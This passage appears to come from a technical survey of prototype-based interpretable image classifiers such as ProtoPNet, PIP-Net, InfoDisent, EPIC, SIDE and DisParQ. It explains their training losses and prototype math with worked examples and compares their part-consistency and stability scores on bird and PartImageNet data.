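clustering loss = (1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − p‖², over the cells z of picture i and the prototypes p of its own class

separation loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − p‖², over the cells z of picture i and the prototypes p of all other classes

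The clustering loss is low if every picture has a cell close to some prototype of its class. The separation loss is low if every picture's cells are far from the prototypes of other classes.

Neither the clustering loss nor the separation loss refers to parts. Because the clustering loss takes a minimum, one close prototype per picture is enough, and the other nine may duplicate it or match the background. The separation loss also penalizes detectors for parts that classes share. A prototype that matched the beaks of all sparrows would raise the loss for every sparrow species but its own. At most, one can expect this loss to produce a detector for the beak of one species.

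The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest cell vector from the training images of its class. The prototype therefore comes from the patch that users see, although the vector may depend on pixels well outside that patch.

Projection can change predictions, but Chen and colleagues prove that it changes class scores by a limited amount if the prototypes move only a short distance. The correct class then loses at most m · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)) points, and any other class gains at most as much, where m is the number of prototypes per class and δ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the prototypes may move. With ten prototypes per class, the limit is between 6.9 and 8.1 points, so the theorem guarantees an unchanged prediction only if the correct class leads by about 14 to 16 points. Even the woodpecker's lead of just under 16 points is within that range.

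The third stage changes only the weights of the final layer. A penalty pushes the weights between each prototype and classes other than its own towards zero, which mostly removes reasoning such as "this is a sparrow because it does not look like a gull".

On cropped bird pictures, ProtoPNet reached 79.2% accuracy with ResNet-34, compared with 82.3% for an ordinary ResNet-34. With VGG-16, it was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network (76.1% compared with 74.6%). Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets gave 84.8% accuracy, but a user would have three times as many prototypes to check.

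*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of prototype-based models, gives three reasons why people consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its final layer is simple, its decisions depend only on the prototypes, and the prototypes are thought to reflect meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two, but whether the prototypes reflect meaningful parts depends on the results of training.

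### A prototype as a 1 × 1 filter

Chen and colleagues describe the prototype layer as a convolution that computes squared distances instead of weighted sums. Expanding the distance shows how close the two are:

‖z − p‖² = ‖z‖² − 2 z·p + ‖p‖²

A 1 × 1 filter with weights p computes the dot product z·p at each cell. The term ‖p‖² is the same for every cell, so it acts like the constant b in an ordinary filter. The term ‖z‖², the squared length of the cell's vector, has no counterpart in an ordinary filter. It increases the distance for cells with large activations.

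The table compares three cells for the prototype p = (2, 1). The cosine is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors.

| Cell z | Dot product | Squared distance | ProtoPNet similarity (ε = 0.0001) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 5 | 0 | 9.21 | 1.00 |
| (3, 1) | 7 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| (6, 2) | 14 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

The filter responds twice as strongly to (6, 2) as to (3, 1), whereas the prototype is much closer to (3, 1). With the same weights, the two detectors would therefore highlight different places in the picture. (ProtoPNet's values never exceed 1, but dividing every number in the vectors by ten leaves both rankings unchanged.)

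A filter in effect responds to any cell with at least a certain amount of a pattern, while a distance-based prototype requires a close match in every channel. If a third channel responds to red and the prototype is (2, 1, 0), the cell (2, 1, 3) still has a dot product of 5, the same as an exact match, because the filter gives red a weight of zero. But its squared distance from the prototype is 9. A prototype for a plain head can therefore fail to match a head of the same shape with a red patch. This helps distinguish species but is a disadvantage when detecting heads in general.

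The extra term, ‖z‖², matters only when comparing different cells. At any single cell it is the same for all prototypes, so the nearest prototype is the one with the highest z·p − ‖p‖²/2, which is an ordinary filter output plus a constant.

Many later models, such as TesNet and Deformable ProtoPNet, use the cosine, which ignores vector length (*This Looks Like Those*, 2023). If all vectors have length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 z·p, so distance and dot product rank the cells identically. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) adds that distances become less informative as the number of channels grows, because all points end up far from one another. In *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, Moffett, Willard and colleagues replaced ProtoPNet's distance with an angular similarity and found that training became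 much less sensitive to the choice of settings.

### PIP-Net

Two patches may have similar vectors without looking alike to people. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with clip-art pictures of two children, who are happy if there is a sun or a dog and sad if there is neither. ProtoPNet encourages all pictures of a class to match the same prototypes, so it could learn one prototype for both suns and dogs. It would classify the pictures correctly, but the prototype would make no sense to a user.

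In PIP-Net, each channel of the last convolutional layer is a prototype, so there are no separate prototype vectors. The number of channels limits PIP-Net to 2,048 prototypes with ResNet-50 and 768 with ConvNeXt-Tiny. Nauta and colleagues reduced the stride of the last layers from 2 to 1, so the final grid has 28 × 28 cells for ResNet-50 and 26 × 26 for ConvNeXt-Tiny.

PIP-Net applies a softmax across the channels at every cell, which makes their values add up to 1. If three channels have the values 4, 1 and 0, the softmax gives the first channel 0.94. If the values are 4, 4 and 0, it gives the first channel 0.50, although that filter's own output has not changed. Because the value of a PIP-Net prototype also depends on the other channels, the prototype is not quite the same as a raw channel.

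To make the prototypes agree with what people see, Nauta and colleagues alter each training picture in two different ways that leave its content recognisable. Let z′ and z″ be the vectors, after the softmax, of the same cell in the two versions. The alignment loss is

−(1/HW) Σ log(z′ · z″)

where the sum runs over all H × W cells. With two channels, the loss at a cell is 0.20 if both versions give (0.9, 0.1), 0.69 if both give (0.5, 0.5), and 1.71 if one gives (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9). It falls to zero only if both versions assign the cell entirely to the same channel.

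One channel could achieve this by winning at every cell of every picture. A second loss prevents that:

−(1/D) Σ_k log(tanh(Σ_b p(b, k)) + ε)

Here D is the number of channels and p(b, k) is the highest value of channel k in image b of the current training batch. The loss is high if a channel is absent from the whole batch. Because tanh levels off quickly, further appearances of a channel after the first reduce the loss only slightly.

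These two losses still do not require filters to detect parts. An upright bar stays an upright bar under mild alterations, so a filter for bars satisfies both losses as well as a filter for legs. Even position-specific filters could satisfy them. If one channel always had the highest activation in the top-left cell, another in the cell next to it, and so on, the two versions of an image would always agree and most channels would appear in every batch. The classification loss discourages this solution because such channels carry no information about the class.

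Nauta and colleagues train with the two losses alone for ten rounds and then add the classification loss for another sixty. Max pooling reduces each channel to one presence score between 0 and 1. The final layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the presence scores. The weights cannot be negative, so a prototype can only raise a class's score. During training, the score s of a class becomes log(s² + 1), which tends to reduce unnecessary weights to zero.

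With ConvNeXt-Tiny, PIP-Net classified birds with 84.3% accuracy using 495 of the 768 channels. On average, about four of these channels supported the predicted class in a given picture. On PartImageNet, a set of ImageNet pictures with labelled parts, PIP-Net reached 85% accuracy, compared with 91% for an ordinary ConvNeXt.

If no familiar prototype is present, all class scores stay near zero, and PIP-Net can return no prediction. In one test, a version trained on cats and dogs used thresholds that accepted 95% of pet pictures but only 0.9% of car pictures and 12.9% of bird pictures. PIP-Net cannot count parts, because max pooling gives one wheel the same score as four. Nauta and colleagues suspect that some prototypes represent a colour or material, such as bright blue, rather than a part.

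*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) relies on competition without the extra losses. Each class owns a fixed set of channels. After the softmax and max pooling, the network scales the vector of channel values to length 1 and compares it with a target that has equal values in the class's own channels and zeros elsewhere. Carretero and colleagues argue that competition drives the channels to different parts, but the training objective can also be met without part detectors. If a class has three channels and each receives one third at every cell, the scaled vector matches the target perfectly even though no channel has located anything.

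### Prototypes for a classifier that already exists

ProtoPNet and PIP-Net retrain the convolutional layers, so their prototypes explain a new classifier. Other methods keep the layers of a trained network frozen. *InfoDisent* (Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor, 2024) rotates the channels, and *EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) does so without changing the predictions. *SIDE* (Dubovik, Struski and colleagues, 2025) shortens InfoDisent's explanations. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (Tan, Zhou and Chen, 2024) instead divides each class's weights into parts.

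| Method | Frozen | Learned | ImageNet accuracy, original → with prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoDisent | Layers before pooling | Rotation of the channels, new class weights | ResNet-50: 80.8% → 67.8% |
| EPIC | Layers before pooling and original class weights | Matrix that mixes the channels | ResNet-50: 80.8% → 80.8% |
| SIDE | Layers before pooling | New mixtures of channels, a few class weights | SwinV2-S, a transformer: 83.4% → 82.6% |
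| Post-hoc part-prototypes | Whole classifier | Division of each class's weights | ResNet-34: 75.1% → 75.1% |

All four methods can use only the features that the frozen layers already compute. Carretero and colleagues point out that this limits the quality of the prototypes. For example, combining a network's channels will not separate beaks from claws if the network does not already distinguish them.

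### InfoDisent and rotated channels

InfoDisent multiplies the vector in every cell by an orthogonal matrix U. Each new channel is a weighted sum of the old ones, and the distances and angles between cell vectors stay the same. To keep U orthogonal during training, Struski and colleagues compute it as exp(W − Wᵀ), where W can be any square matrix and exp is the matrix exponential.

The method then replaces average pooling with the highest positive value in each new channel minus the size of the most negative one. A map with the values 5, 1, 0 and −2 gives 5 − 2 = 3, while its mean is 1. At most two cells per channel can affect the class scores. Struski and colleagues expect this bottleneck to push each channel towards a single concept, but they train with the ordinary classification loss, which does not measure whether that happens.

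The new class weights cannot be negative, which is meant to restrict the classifier to positive evidence. But a channel's pooled value can still be negative, and it then lowers the score of every class that uses the channel. InfoDisent's prototype explanations show only channels with positive values, so users must look for negative evidence in a separate heatmap, which marks positive and negative activations in different colours.

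The change in pooling makes InfoDisent a different classifier from the original network. On cropped bird pictures, accuracy hardly changed. ResNet-50 fell from 83.2% to 83.0%, and ConvNeXt-Tiny rose from 83.8% to 84.1%. Struski and colleagues also say the method matches ordinary networks on ImageNet. This is nearly true of some transformers, such as MaxViT (83.4% and 83.3%), but Borycki and colleagues report losses of 13 points for ResNet-50 and 1.6 points for ConvNeXt-Large. When the original ResNet-50 is right and InfoDisent is wrong, InfoDisent's prototypes cannot explain the original's answer.

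Struski and colleagues also measured how strongly the channels correlate with one another. The correlation was lower than in the original network in nine of 14 comparisons, equal in three and higher in two. In ConvNeXt-Large, the measure rose from 3.0 to 8.7. The rotation therefore does not reliably make the channels more independent.

### EPIC and purity

EPIC keeps average pooling, which makes it possible to cancel the change to the channels exactly. The mean of the mixed vectors Uz equals U times the mean of the original vectors. If A is the matrix of class weights, replacing it with AU⁻¹ gives

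(AU⁻¹) · mean(Uz) = A · mean(z)

so every class score stays the same. This would not work with max pooling, because the maximum of a sum is generally not the sum of the maxima.

Only U changes during training, and the aim is to increase purity. For channel k, Borycki and colleagues take the training pictures with the highest total activation and find the cell in each where the channel peaks. If p is the vector at that cell, then

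purity = p(k) / ‖p‖

Suppose p = (4, 3). Its length is 5, so the purity of the first channel is 4/5 = 0.8. The rotation

U = (0.8, 0.6; −0.6, 0.8)

Rotating p from (4, 3) to (5, 0) raises the purity to 1. If the original class weights are (1, 2), the same rotation changes them to (2, 1). The cell's contribution is therefore 10 both before the rotation (1 × 4 + 2 × 3) and after it (2 × 5 + 1 × 0).

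A rotation that makes one channel purer can make another less pure. If the second channel peaks at a cell with the vector (0, 5), its purity is 1 before the rotation. The rotation changes the vector to (3, 4), which lowers the channel's purity to 0.8. No rotation can make both channels pure, because (4, 3) and (0, 5) are not perpendicular and rotations preserve angles. EPIC also allows any invertible matrix, which can map the two vectors to separate axes.

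EPIC trains for 20 rounds. It starts with 100 pictures per channel, reduces the number to five, and reselects them every two rounds because changing the matrix also changes which pictures activate a channel most. To explain a prediction, EPIC picks the channels with the largest products of class weight and positive mean activation and shows the five pictures for each. In Borycki and colleagues' example from ResNet-18, the pictures for the original channels looked unrelated, while those for the trained channels looked consistent.

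EPIC requires a single linear layer after pooling, but ConvNeXt has a normalisation step between the two. The inverse matrix therefore has to act before this step, and a channel's contribution is no longer a fixed weight times its mean. ConvNeXt-Large kept its accuracy of 84.4%, but this is not evidence that the explanations are right, because any invertible matrix, even a random one, leaves the predictions unchanged.

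High purity does not establish that a channel detects one part either. It measures how few channels are active at a peak, not how many things can cause the peak. If digital clocks and cauliflowers both gave the vector (5, 0), the first channel would have a purity of 1 and still be polysemantic. The training also considers only the strongest pictures, and the earlier results for ResNet-50 suggest that weaker activations account for most of a channel's effect. (Nauta and colleagues use "purity" for something else, namely how consistently a prototype's patches contain the same labelled part.)

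Two other methods use the same cancellation for different purposes. *ProDG* (2026) uses an image generator to make example pictures for the rotated channels, so it needs no training pictures. *PiPS* (2026) rotates the channels of segmentation networks, which label every pixel, and favours channels that are active in small, compact areas. Compactness depends on where a channel is active in its map, while EPIC's purity depends on the other channels at one place, so a channel could have either property without the other.

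### Shorter explanations with SIDE

InfoDisent can involve hundreds of prototypes in one prediction. In an ImageNet example from Dubovik and colleagues, all 768 channels were active, and the four strongest supplied only 30% of the class score. SIDE adds three changes:

- A trainable layer of 1 × 1 filters expands the frozen network's 768 channels to as many as 2,048 mixtures. With average pooling, the extra mixtures would add nothing that a linear layer could not already compute, but with InfoDisent's pooling they can.
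- Each class receives its own probability between 0 and 1, independent of the other classes. The training loss ignores wrong classes whose probability is already low, which matters when each picture has one correct class and 999 wrong ones.
- Class weights that reach zero stay there. After the first round of training, SIDE keeps only the largest weights, about ten per class on average, and then trains further to recover accuracy.

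A last training stage encourages the network to give only the correct class a probability above 0.5.

On ImageNet with SwinV2-S, SIDE reached 82.6% accuracy with 8.6 prototypes per prediction, compared with 81.4% and 768 prototypes for InfoDisent. With about seven weights per class, SIDE reached 81.6%. SIDE's explanations are shorter, but by less than these counts imply, because InfoDisent's count includes every channel, however weak, while SIDE's includes only prototypes linked to classes with a probability above 0.5, or to the top class if no class exceeds 0.5. In the example above, only 21 of InfoDisent's 768 channels had a value above 0.2.

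SIDE gives another example of filters for upright structures. For the class "picket fence", two prototypes responded to rows of closely spaced slats, a third to narrow posts, and a fourth to thicker pillars and mushroom stems. Pillars and mushroom stems have little in common besides their shape, so the fourth prototype looks more like a shape detector than a part detector. The evidence is still only the patches with the strongest responses, which do not show how the prototype would respond to a fallen pillar.

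### Dividing the class weights

Tan and colleagues leave the channels alone and look for parts in the class weights. Let v be the weight vector of one class. They write it as a sum of k vectors, one for each prototype:

v = q(1) + q(2) + … + q(k)

The class activation map is the dot product of v with each cell, so it splits into k maps that add up to the original. The class score splits in the same way. Each q(i) works as a 1 × 1 dot-product filter. One filter might respond to the bird's head and another to its wing.

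The method finds the vectors in three steps:

1. It stacks the cell vectors from many pictures of the class into a matrix F and approximates F by a product E · P, in which no number may be negative. The k rows of P are the initial prototypes, and E records how much of each prototype every cell contains. Because the prototypes can only add up and never cancel out, they tend to correspond to parts.
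2. It multiplies each prototype by a constant so that their sum comes as close as possible to v.
3. It divides the remainder among the prototypes. An optimiser chooses the shares so that the heatmap of each share resembles the heatmap of the prototype that receives it.

For example, let v = (3, 1, −1), with initial prototypes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The best constants are 3 and 1, which leaves a remainder of (0, 0, −1). Splitting the remainder equally gives (3, 0, −0.5) and (0, 1, −0.5), which add up to v.

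The third step guarantees unchanged accuracy, and most of that accuracy depends on it. Tan and colleagues found that adding the remainder raised a ResNet-34's accuracy on ImageNet from 16.4% to 75.1% with three prototypes per class, and from 28.4% to 75.1% with ten. The vectors from the first two steps are the most likely to represent parts, but they classify poorly without the remainder. This is probably because the first step describes what pictures of the class contain, whereas the class weights have to separate the class from 999 others. Because the heatmaps are similar, the added shares respond in roughly the same places, but not necessarily to the same feature.

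The researcher also chooses the number of parts. With k = 3, the prototypes for birds corresponded to the head, belly and wing. With k = 5, they also included the legs and breast, and with k = 10, the throat and tail. The network's weights were the same in every case, so the method cannot show how many parts the classifier itself distinguishes.

Keeping the trained network is a clear advantage on large datasets. When Tan and colleagues added ProtoPNet's prototypes to the same ResNet-34, the network's ImageNet accuracy fell to 65.5%. TesNet and ProtoPool needed more than the 24 GB of memory on their graphics card.

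### When a detector counts as a part detector

None of the losses in these methods directly measures whether a detector finds most instances of a part and ignores other things, so only a separate test with labelled parts can justify calling it a "part detector".

A raw channel can pass such a test, as AlexNet's filter for people's heads did reasonably well. Raw channels also have the advantage of belonging to the original classifier and requiring no further choices by the researcher. ResNet-50 sets negative values to zero separately in each channel just before pooling. This treats the original channels differently from mixtures of them, which may help explain why training aligns some concepts with single channels. ConvNeXt has no such step just before pooling, so there is less reason to expect its raw channels to match parts better than well-chosen mixtures do.

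A rotated channel needs the same test, on images not used to choose the rotation. If it passes, it is as much a part detector as a raw channel, since both are weighted sums at each cell. If the matrix U is orthogonal, the channel's new class weight is the dot product of the old class weights with its own row of U, so the other rows do not affect it. If U is invertible but not orthogonal, changing one channel can alter the class weights of all the others. The channel may then still detect its part reliably, but the contribution to the class score credited to it depends on how the researcher defined the other channels.

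A prototype vector learned by ProtoPNet is certain to match the patch it came from, but not necessarily any other. Max pooling returns a best match even when the part is missing, so the prototype becomes a detector only when combined with a minimum similarity. It should then detect the part in other pictures and reject pictures without it. Because of the separation loss, a successful prototype would usually detect a part of one class, such as the head of a red-bellied woodpecker, so a test on the heads of all birds would count most of its correct rejections as misses. Tan and colleagues' vectors are also class-specific. The test should use their final vectors, with the remainder included, because those produce the class score.

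## Testing whether a prototype keeps to one part

Studies of prototype-based methods long used a few example patches to argue that a prototype represents one part. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) replaced the examples with two scores that cover every prototype in a model. Both scores use the 15 labelled points in the bird dataset CUB-200-2011.

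### Consistency and stability

For each picture x, the method enlarges the prototype's similarity map to the picture's size and centres a 72 × 72 pixel box on the highest value. It then records which labelled points lie inside the box as a list, o(x), of 15 ones and zeros.

Huang and colleagues measure consistency by averaging these lists over all test pictures of the prototype's class. For each point, the average is the share of pictures in which the box contains it. A prototype is consistent if the largest share is at least 0.8, and the model's consistency score is the percentage of its prototypes that are consistent.

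The stability test adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each picture and computes the list o(x) again. A prototype's stability is the share of pictures in which o(x) stays exactly the same, and the model's score is the average over its prototypes.

Suppose a species has 30 test pictures, and a prototype's box contains the crown in 25 of them, the beak in 21 and the throat in 12. The largest share is 25/30 = 0.83, so the prototype is consistent. If the box contained the crown in only 23 pictures, the largest share would be 0.77 and the prototype would not be consistent. If the box contains the same parts before and after noise is added in 18 of the 30 pictures, the prototype's stability is 18/30 = 0.6. In a real example, one prototype for the Yellow-billed Cuckoo had a largest share of 0.97, on the head. Another had a largest share of 0.33 and moved between the wing, belly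 and feet.

The box covers about a tenth of a 224 × 224 picture, so it can contain several points on a bird's head. A consistent prototype may therefore respond to the crown, the eye or the whole head. The test can also be too strict, because it treats the left and right wings as separate points. A prototype that always found the visible wing could fail if some birds face left and others face right.

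The stability score counts a prototype as perfectly stable even if it always marks empty background, because its list of 15 zeros is the same with and without noise. Both scores also use only pictures of the prototype's own class and ignore how strong the response is. They test whether a prototype finds its part, but not whether it stays inactive when the part is missing.

The table gives the scores on ResNet-34, with the range over five backbones in brackets. Deformable ProtoPNet uses prototypes made of several pieces that can move relative to one another.

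| Model | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0 (10.0–21.5) | 21.6 (19.8–28.9) |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 (15.1–31.6) | 53.8 (53.8–60.4) |
| ProtoPool | 32.4 (32.4–48.5) | 57.6 (55.3–62.7) |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9 (39.9–61.4) | 57.0 (53.5–64.7) |
| TesNet | 53.3 (46.8–63.1) | 65.4 (58.2–67.5) |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 70.6 (56.5–72.0) | 72.1 (63.5–72.1) |

Fewer than a third of ProtoPNet's prototypes were consistent, even with its best backbone. The strict treatment of wings may explain some of the failures, but it affects all the models, and several did much better.

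Huang and colleagues built their own model by modifying ProtoPNet. They replaced the distance with a dot product, added a loss that keeps a class's prototypes perpendicular, and changed the training settings. Together, these changes raised consistency on ResNet-34 from 15.1 to 52.9, but it is unclear how much each contributed.

Letting prototypes affect only their own class raised the score further, to 67.5. This eases ProtoPNet's problem with parts that several species share. A last addition, which raised consistency to 70.6, is an alignment loss:

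average over cells i, j of max(|t(i, j; deep) − t(i, j; shallow)| − 0.1, 0)

Here t(i, j) is the cosine similarity between the vectors of two cells in a deep or a shallow layer. The loss is high when two cells differ in the shallow layer but have nearly the same vector in the deep one, which discourages the deep layer from spreading the same information over the whole grid.

### OPAL on the same scores

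In August 2026, Carretero and colleagues reported both scores for OPAL, which reserves a fixed set of channels for each class. The table adds two models that their comparison leaves out, TesNet and the model by Huang and colleagues. ProtoPShare merges similar prototypes of a trained ProtoPNet, and LucidPPN separates colour from other features.

| Model | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPShare | 9.9 | 58.8 |
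| ProtoTree | 16.4 | 23.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| ProtoPool | 35.7 | 58.4 |
| TesNet (ResNet-152) | 48.6 | 60.0 |
| PIP-Net | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| OPAL | 50.5 | 75.9 |
| Huang and colleagues' model (ResNet-152) | 62.1 | 70.8 |
| LucidPPN | 71.2 | 66.3 |

OPAL ranks second on stability but third on consistency once the table includes Huang and colleagues' model. The ranking also mixes models with different backbones. The figures for ProtoTree, ProtoPNet and ProtoPool match the earlier results for ResNet-152, while OPAL uses ConvNeXt-Tiny. TesNet with a DenseNet-121 backbone reached a consistency of 63.1, well above OPAL's.

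Differences in training may explain the two highest scores. LucidPPN learns from part masks from a separate part-discovery network, which gives it more direct guidance about parts. PIP-Net learns to give the same answer for two altered versions of a picture, which is close to what the stability score measures.

Without max pooling and the softmax across channels, OPAL's consistency fell from 50.5 to 40.3 and its stability from 75.9 to 65.1, while accuracy hardly changed (85.6% to 85.0%). These two steps seem to make OPAL's channels keep to one part more often, but about half of the full model's prototypes still fail the consistency test.

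### A comparison across many measures

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) trained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net with the same backbone, ResNet-50. They evaluated the networks with 22 measures on four datasets: the birds, Stanford Cars, NICO and AWA2. NICO shows ten kinds of animal, and they chose test pictures with different backgrounds from those in training. For AWA2, the networks had to predict 49 visible attributes of animals, such as stripes.

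The table gives accuracy, followed by the average number of active prototypes per image. A prototype counts as active if its similarity is more than a tenth of the highest similarity.

| Dataset | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 70.2%; 1,348 | 67.3%; 168 | 74.0%; 68 |
| Cars | 82.6%; 1,198 | 83.3%; 170 | 85.8%; 69 |
| NICO | 90.0%; 16 | 89.9%; 3 | 91.4%; 71 |
| AWA2 | 43.9%; 184 | 46.3%; 88 | 62.4%; 70 |

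PIP-Net was the most accurate on all four datasets. Its prototypes also responded in the most clearly separate places and changed least when the researchers altered colours, added noise or compressed the pictures. On pictures of birds, ProtoPNet's prototypes overlapped least with the background and ProtoPool's overlapped most. ProtoPNet's pruning step, which is meant to remove background prototypes, lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 69.1% and left the overlap almost unchanged.

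All three models had low part consistency, with PIP-Net slightly ahead. This score averages the shares of all parts, whereas Huang and colleagues' score takes the largest. If the average covers all 15 points, a prototype that always marked only the beak would score 1/15, or about 7%. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a prototype moves between parts. The published heatmaps are stronger evidence, because the best match in a test picture often shows something different from the nearest training patch.

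The models were also less accurate than in the original studies. ProtoPNet and ProtoPool scored 5 to 10 points lower on birds and cars. PIP-Net scored about 8 points lower, which Schlinge and colleagues attribute mainly to its grid of 7 × 7 cells instead of 28 × 28. A coarser grid would also make neighbouring parts harder to separate, so the original PIP-Net may keep to parts better than this comparison suggests.

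### Splitting a PIP-Net channel

PIP-Net's channels can mix parts even on the finer grid. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) shows a channel of a bird classifier whose strongest patches include both heads and wings. The paper's method, YoursProtoP, splits such a channel in two with a user's help.

To find candidates, it compares the vectors of a channel's strongest patches and looks for groups in which every patch is similar to every other. It flags a channel if there are two separate groups of at least two patches each, and ranks the flagged channels by how different the groups are. The split then takes three steps:

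1. The method copies the channel's filter and class weights into a new channel.
2. The user labels the patches as concept A, concept B or something else.
3. Training adjusts only the two filters, so that one responds to A and the other to B. It then refits their class weights.

If p(A) and p(B) are the two channels' outputs after the softmax, the loss is −log p(A) for a patch of concept A and −log p(B) for a patch of concept B. Because the channels compete in the softmax, raising one lowers the other. For patches that belong to other channels, the loss is 2 · [h(p(A)) + h(p(B))], with

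h(p) = max(0, −log(1 − p) − 0.1)

This term is zero until an output exceeds about 0.095, so the new channels may respond weakly to other things without a penalty.

Michalski and colleagues tested the method with 54 people, 18 for each of three datasets. Each person saw the ten highest-ranked channels of a ConvNeXt-Tiny PIP-Net, judged which were inconsistent, and labelled the patches of those channels. The program split the channels during the session, and the participants then judged whether the new channels were more consistent.

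| Dataset | Judged inconsistent | More consistent after the split | Agreement between users on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% |
| Pets | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% |

The first column does not estimate how common mixed channels are, because people saw only the ten that the algorithm ranked worst. The second column has no control, such as an arbitrary split, and participants may have favored a division they had just made. The low agreement on pets may mean that some channels contained more than two concepts, which a single split cannot separate.

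Part labels provide a check that does not depend on the participants' opinions. When the algorithm chose the groups for ten bird channels, average purity rose from 0.84 to 0.90, and accuracy stayed at 84.3%. Purity, as Nauta and colleagues define it, covers only a channel's ten strongest patches, so it does not measure weaker responses. On FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew. Splitting a few bad channels seems to have little effect on accuracy, but repairing a whole network this way might reduce it more.

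### Asking people to find the region

*CFM* and *DisParQ* look for parts in the patch vectors of large pretrained transformers. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on patch vectors from CLIP-DINOiser, a version of CLIP that gives similar areas of a picture similar vectors. They had five people rate each of about 1,000 features and found the features highly consistent.

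Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DisParQ*, published in October, describe a picture through a small number of regions:

1. A frozen DINOv2 computes vectors for the picture's patches, and a second network, AnyUp, converts them to a finer grid.
2. DisParQ compares the vector z at every location with 1,024 prototypes w(n). A softmax over the values −‖z − w(n)‖² gives each prototype's share of the location. The method keeps the 16 prototypes with the highest average shares.
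3. It assigns each location to exactly one of the 16.
4. For each region, it stores a short code for how the region differs from its prototype, such as the type of wheel.
5. A small transformer reconstructs DINOv2's summary vector from the regions and codes alone.

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and uses no class or part labels. A linear classifier reached 83.2% on ImageNet with the reconstructed vector and 83.4% with DINOv2's own vector, so the description loses little that matters for classification.

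Pardyl and colleagues then asked 120 people to match prototypes to regions. Each question showed a prototype's strongest patches next to a new picture with four marked regions. Participants chose the region that matched the prototype or answered "None of the above", so guessing would be right at most 25% of the time. They were correct 69% of the time for DisParQ, 60% for PIP-Net and 53% for CFM (51.5% in the detailed results).

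| Dataset | DisParQ | PIP-Net | CFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 65.0% | 63.6% | 50.0% |
| Cars | 72.9% | 63.6% | 56.7% |
| PartImageNet | 69.3% | 53.2% | 48.6% |

In the matching task on birds, the difference between DisParQ and PIP-Net was not significant, but in a separate task people rated DisParQ's bird prototypes as clearly more consistent. On PartImageNet, DisParQ's prototypes were easier to match, but people gave all three methods similarly low consistency ratings. A prototype that mixes heads and wings can still be easy to match if the new picture shows only one of the two, so the matching task is a poor test of consistency.

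The results probably hold for other people, since the study had 120 participants. It is less certain that they hold for other prototypes, since each task used only 21 per method, about seven per dataset. The task may also favour DisParQ, because CFM's regions can overlap and DisParQ's never do, and overlap could make some of the choices hard to tell apart.

### Method or backbone

The comparison with CFM does not isolate the effect of the method, because the backbones, CLIP-DINOiser and DINOv2, produce different vectors. Pardyl and colleagues tested PIP-Net more fairly by running it on DINOv2 as well. They also tested ProtoQuant, which assigns patches to a learned set of vectors. The table shows results on PartImageNet before classifier training. Purity measures the extent to which each prototype's area on the object belongs to one labelled part. Retrieval measures how often the most similar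 region in another image shows the same part.

| Method on DINOv2 | Purity | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, backbone retrained | 26.4 | 31.7% |
| PIP-Net, backbone frozen | 50.7 | 61.3% |
| PIP-Net, backbone frozen, finer grid | 68.5 | 66.6% |
| ProtoQuant, backbone frozen | 82.1 | 79.2% |
| DisParQ, backbone frozen, finer grid | 81.5 | 79.7% |

Leaving DINOv2 unchanged and using a finer grid raised PIP-Net's purity by 42 points, and replacing PIP-Net with DisParQ added another 13. Much of the part information therefore seems to come from DINOv2. ProtoQuant scored nearly the same as DisParQ, which suggests that other designs can extract this information too.

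DisParQ had a clearer advantage on a measure of whether a prototype covers the same part in every picture. It scored 16.3, compared with 10.2 for PIP-Net on the finer grid and 7.3 for ProtoQuant. The method thus contributes something beyond the backbone, but the best score is still low. (This measure differs from Huang and colleagues' consistency, so the numbers are not comparable.)

### Beyond labelled bird parts

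Most of the evidence on consistency comes from birds because few datasets label parts. Carretero and colleagues compared accuracy on five datasets, but only the bird dataset had the labels they needed to measure consistency. Schlinge and colleagues measured part consistency only on birds for the same reason. The 15 points labelled on the birds leave out many features, such as a ring around the eye or a bar on the wing. A prototype that reliably activated on the wing bar would count as consistent only if one of the labelled points happened to fall in the prototype's box.

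The labels also cannot show which feature of a part a prototype responds to. A prototype whose box always contains the crown might respond to the shape of the head, a red patch, or the edge between the head and the sky. Random noise leaves all three largely intact, so the stability score does not distinguish between them. Recolouring the crown or replacing the background would test this more directly.

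Birds are also an easy case in some respects, since most pictures show one animal with its parts in a familiar arrangement. A prototype that responds to upright shapes or to a fixed place in the frame could score well, and Huang and colleagues do not appear to report what a fixed point would score. PartImageNet, which has 40 kinds of labelled part on various objects, makes such shortcuts harder.
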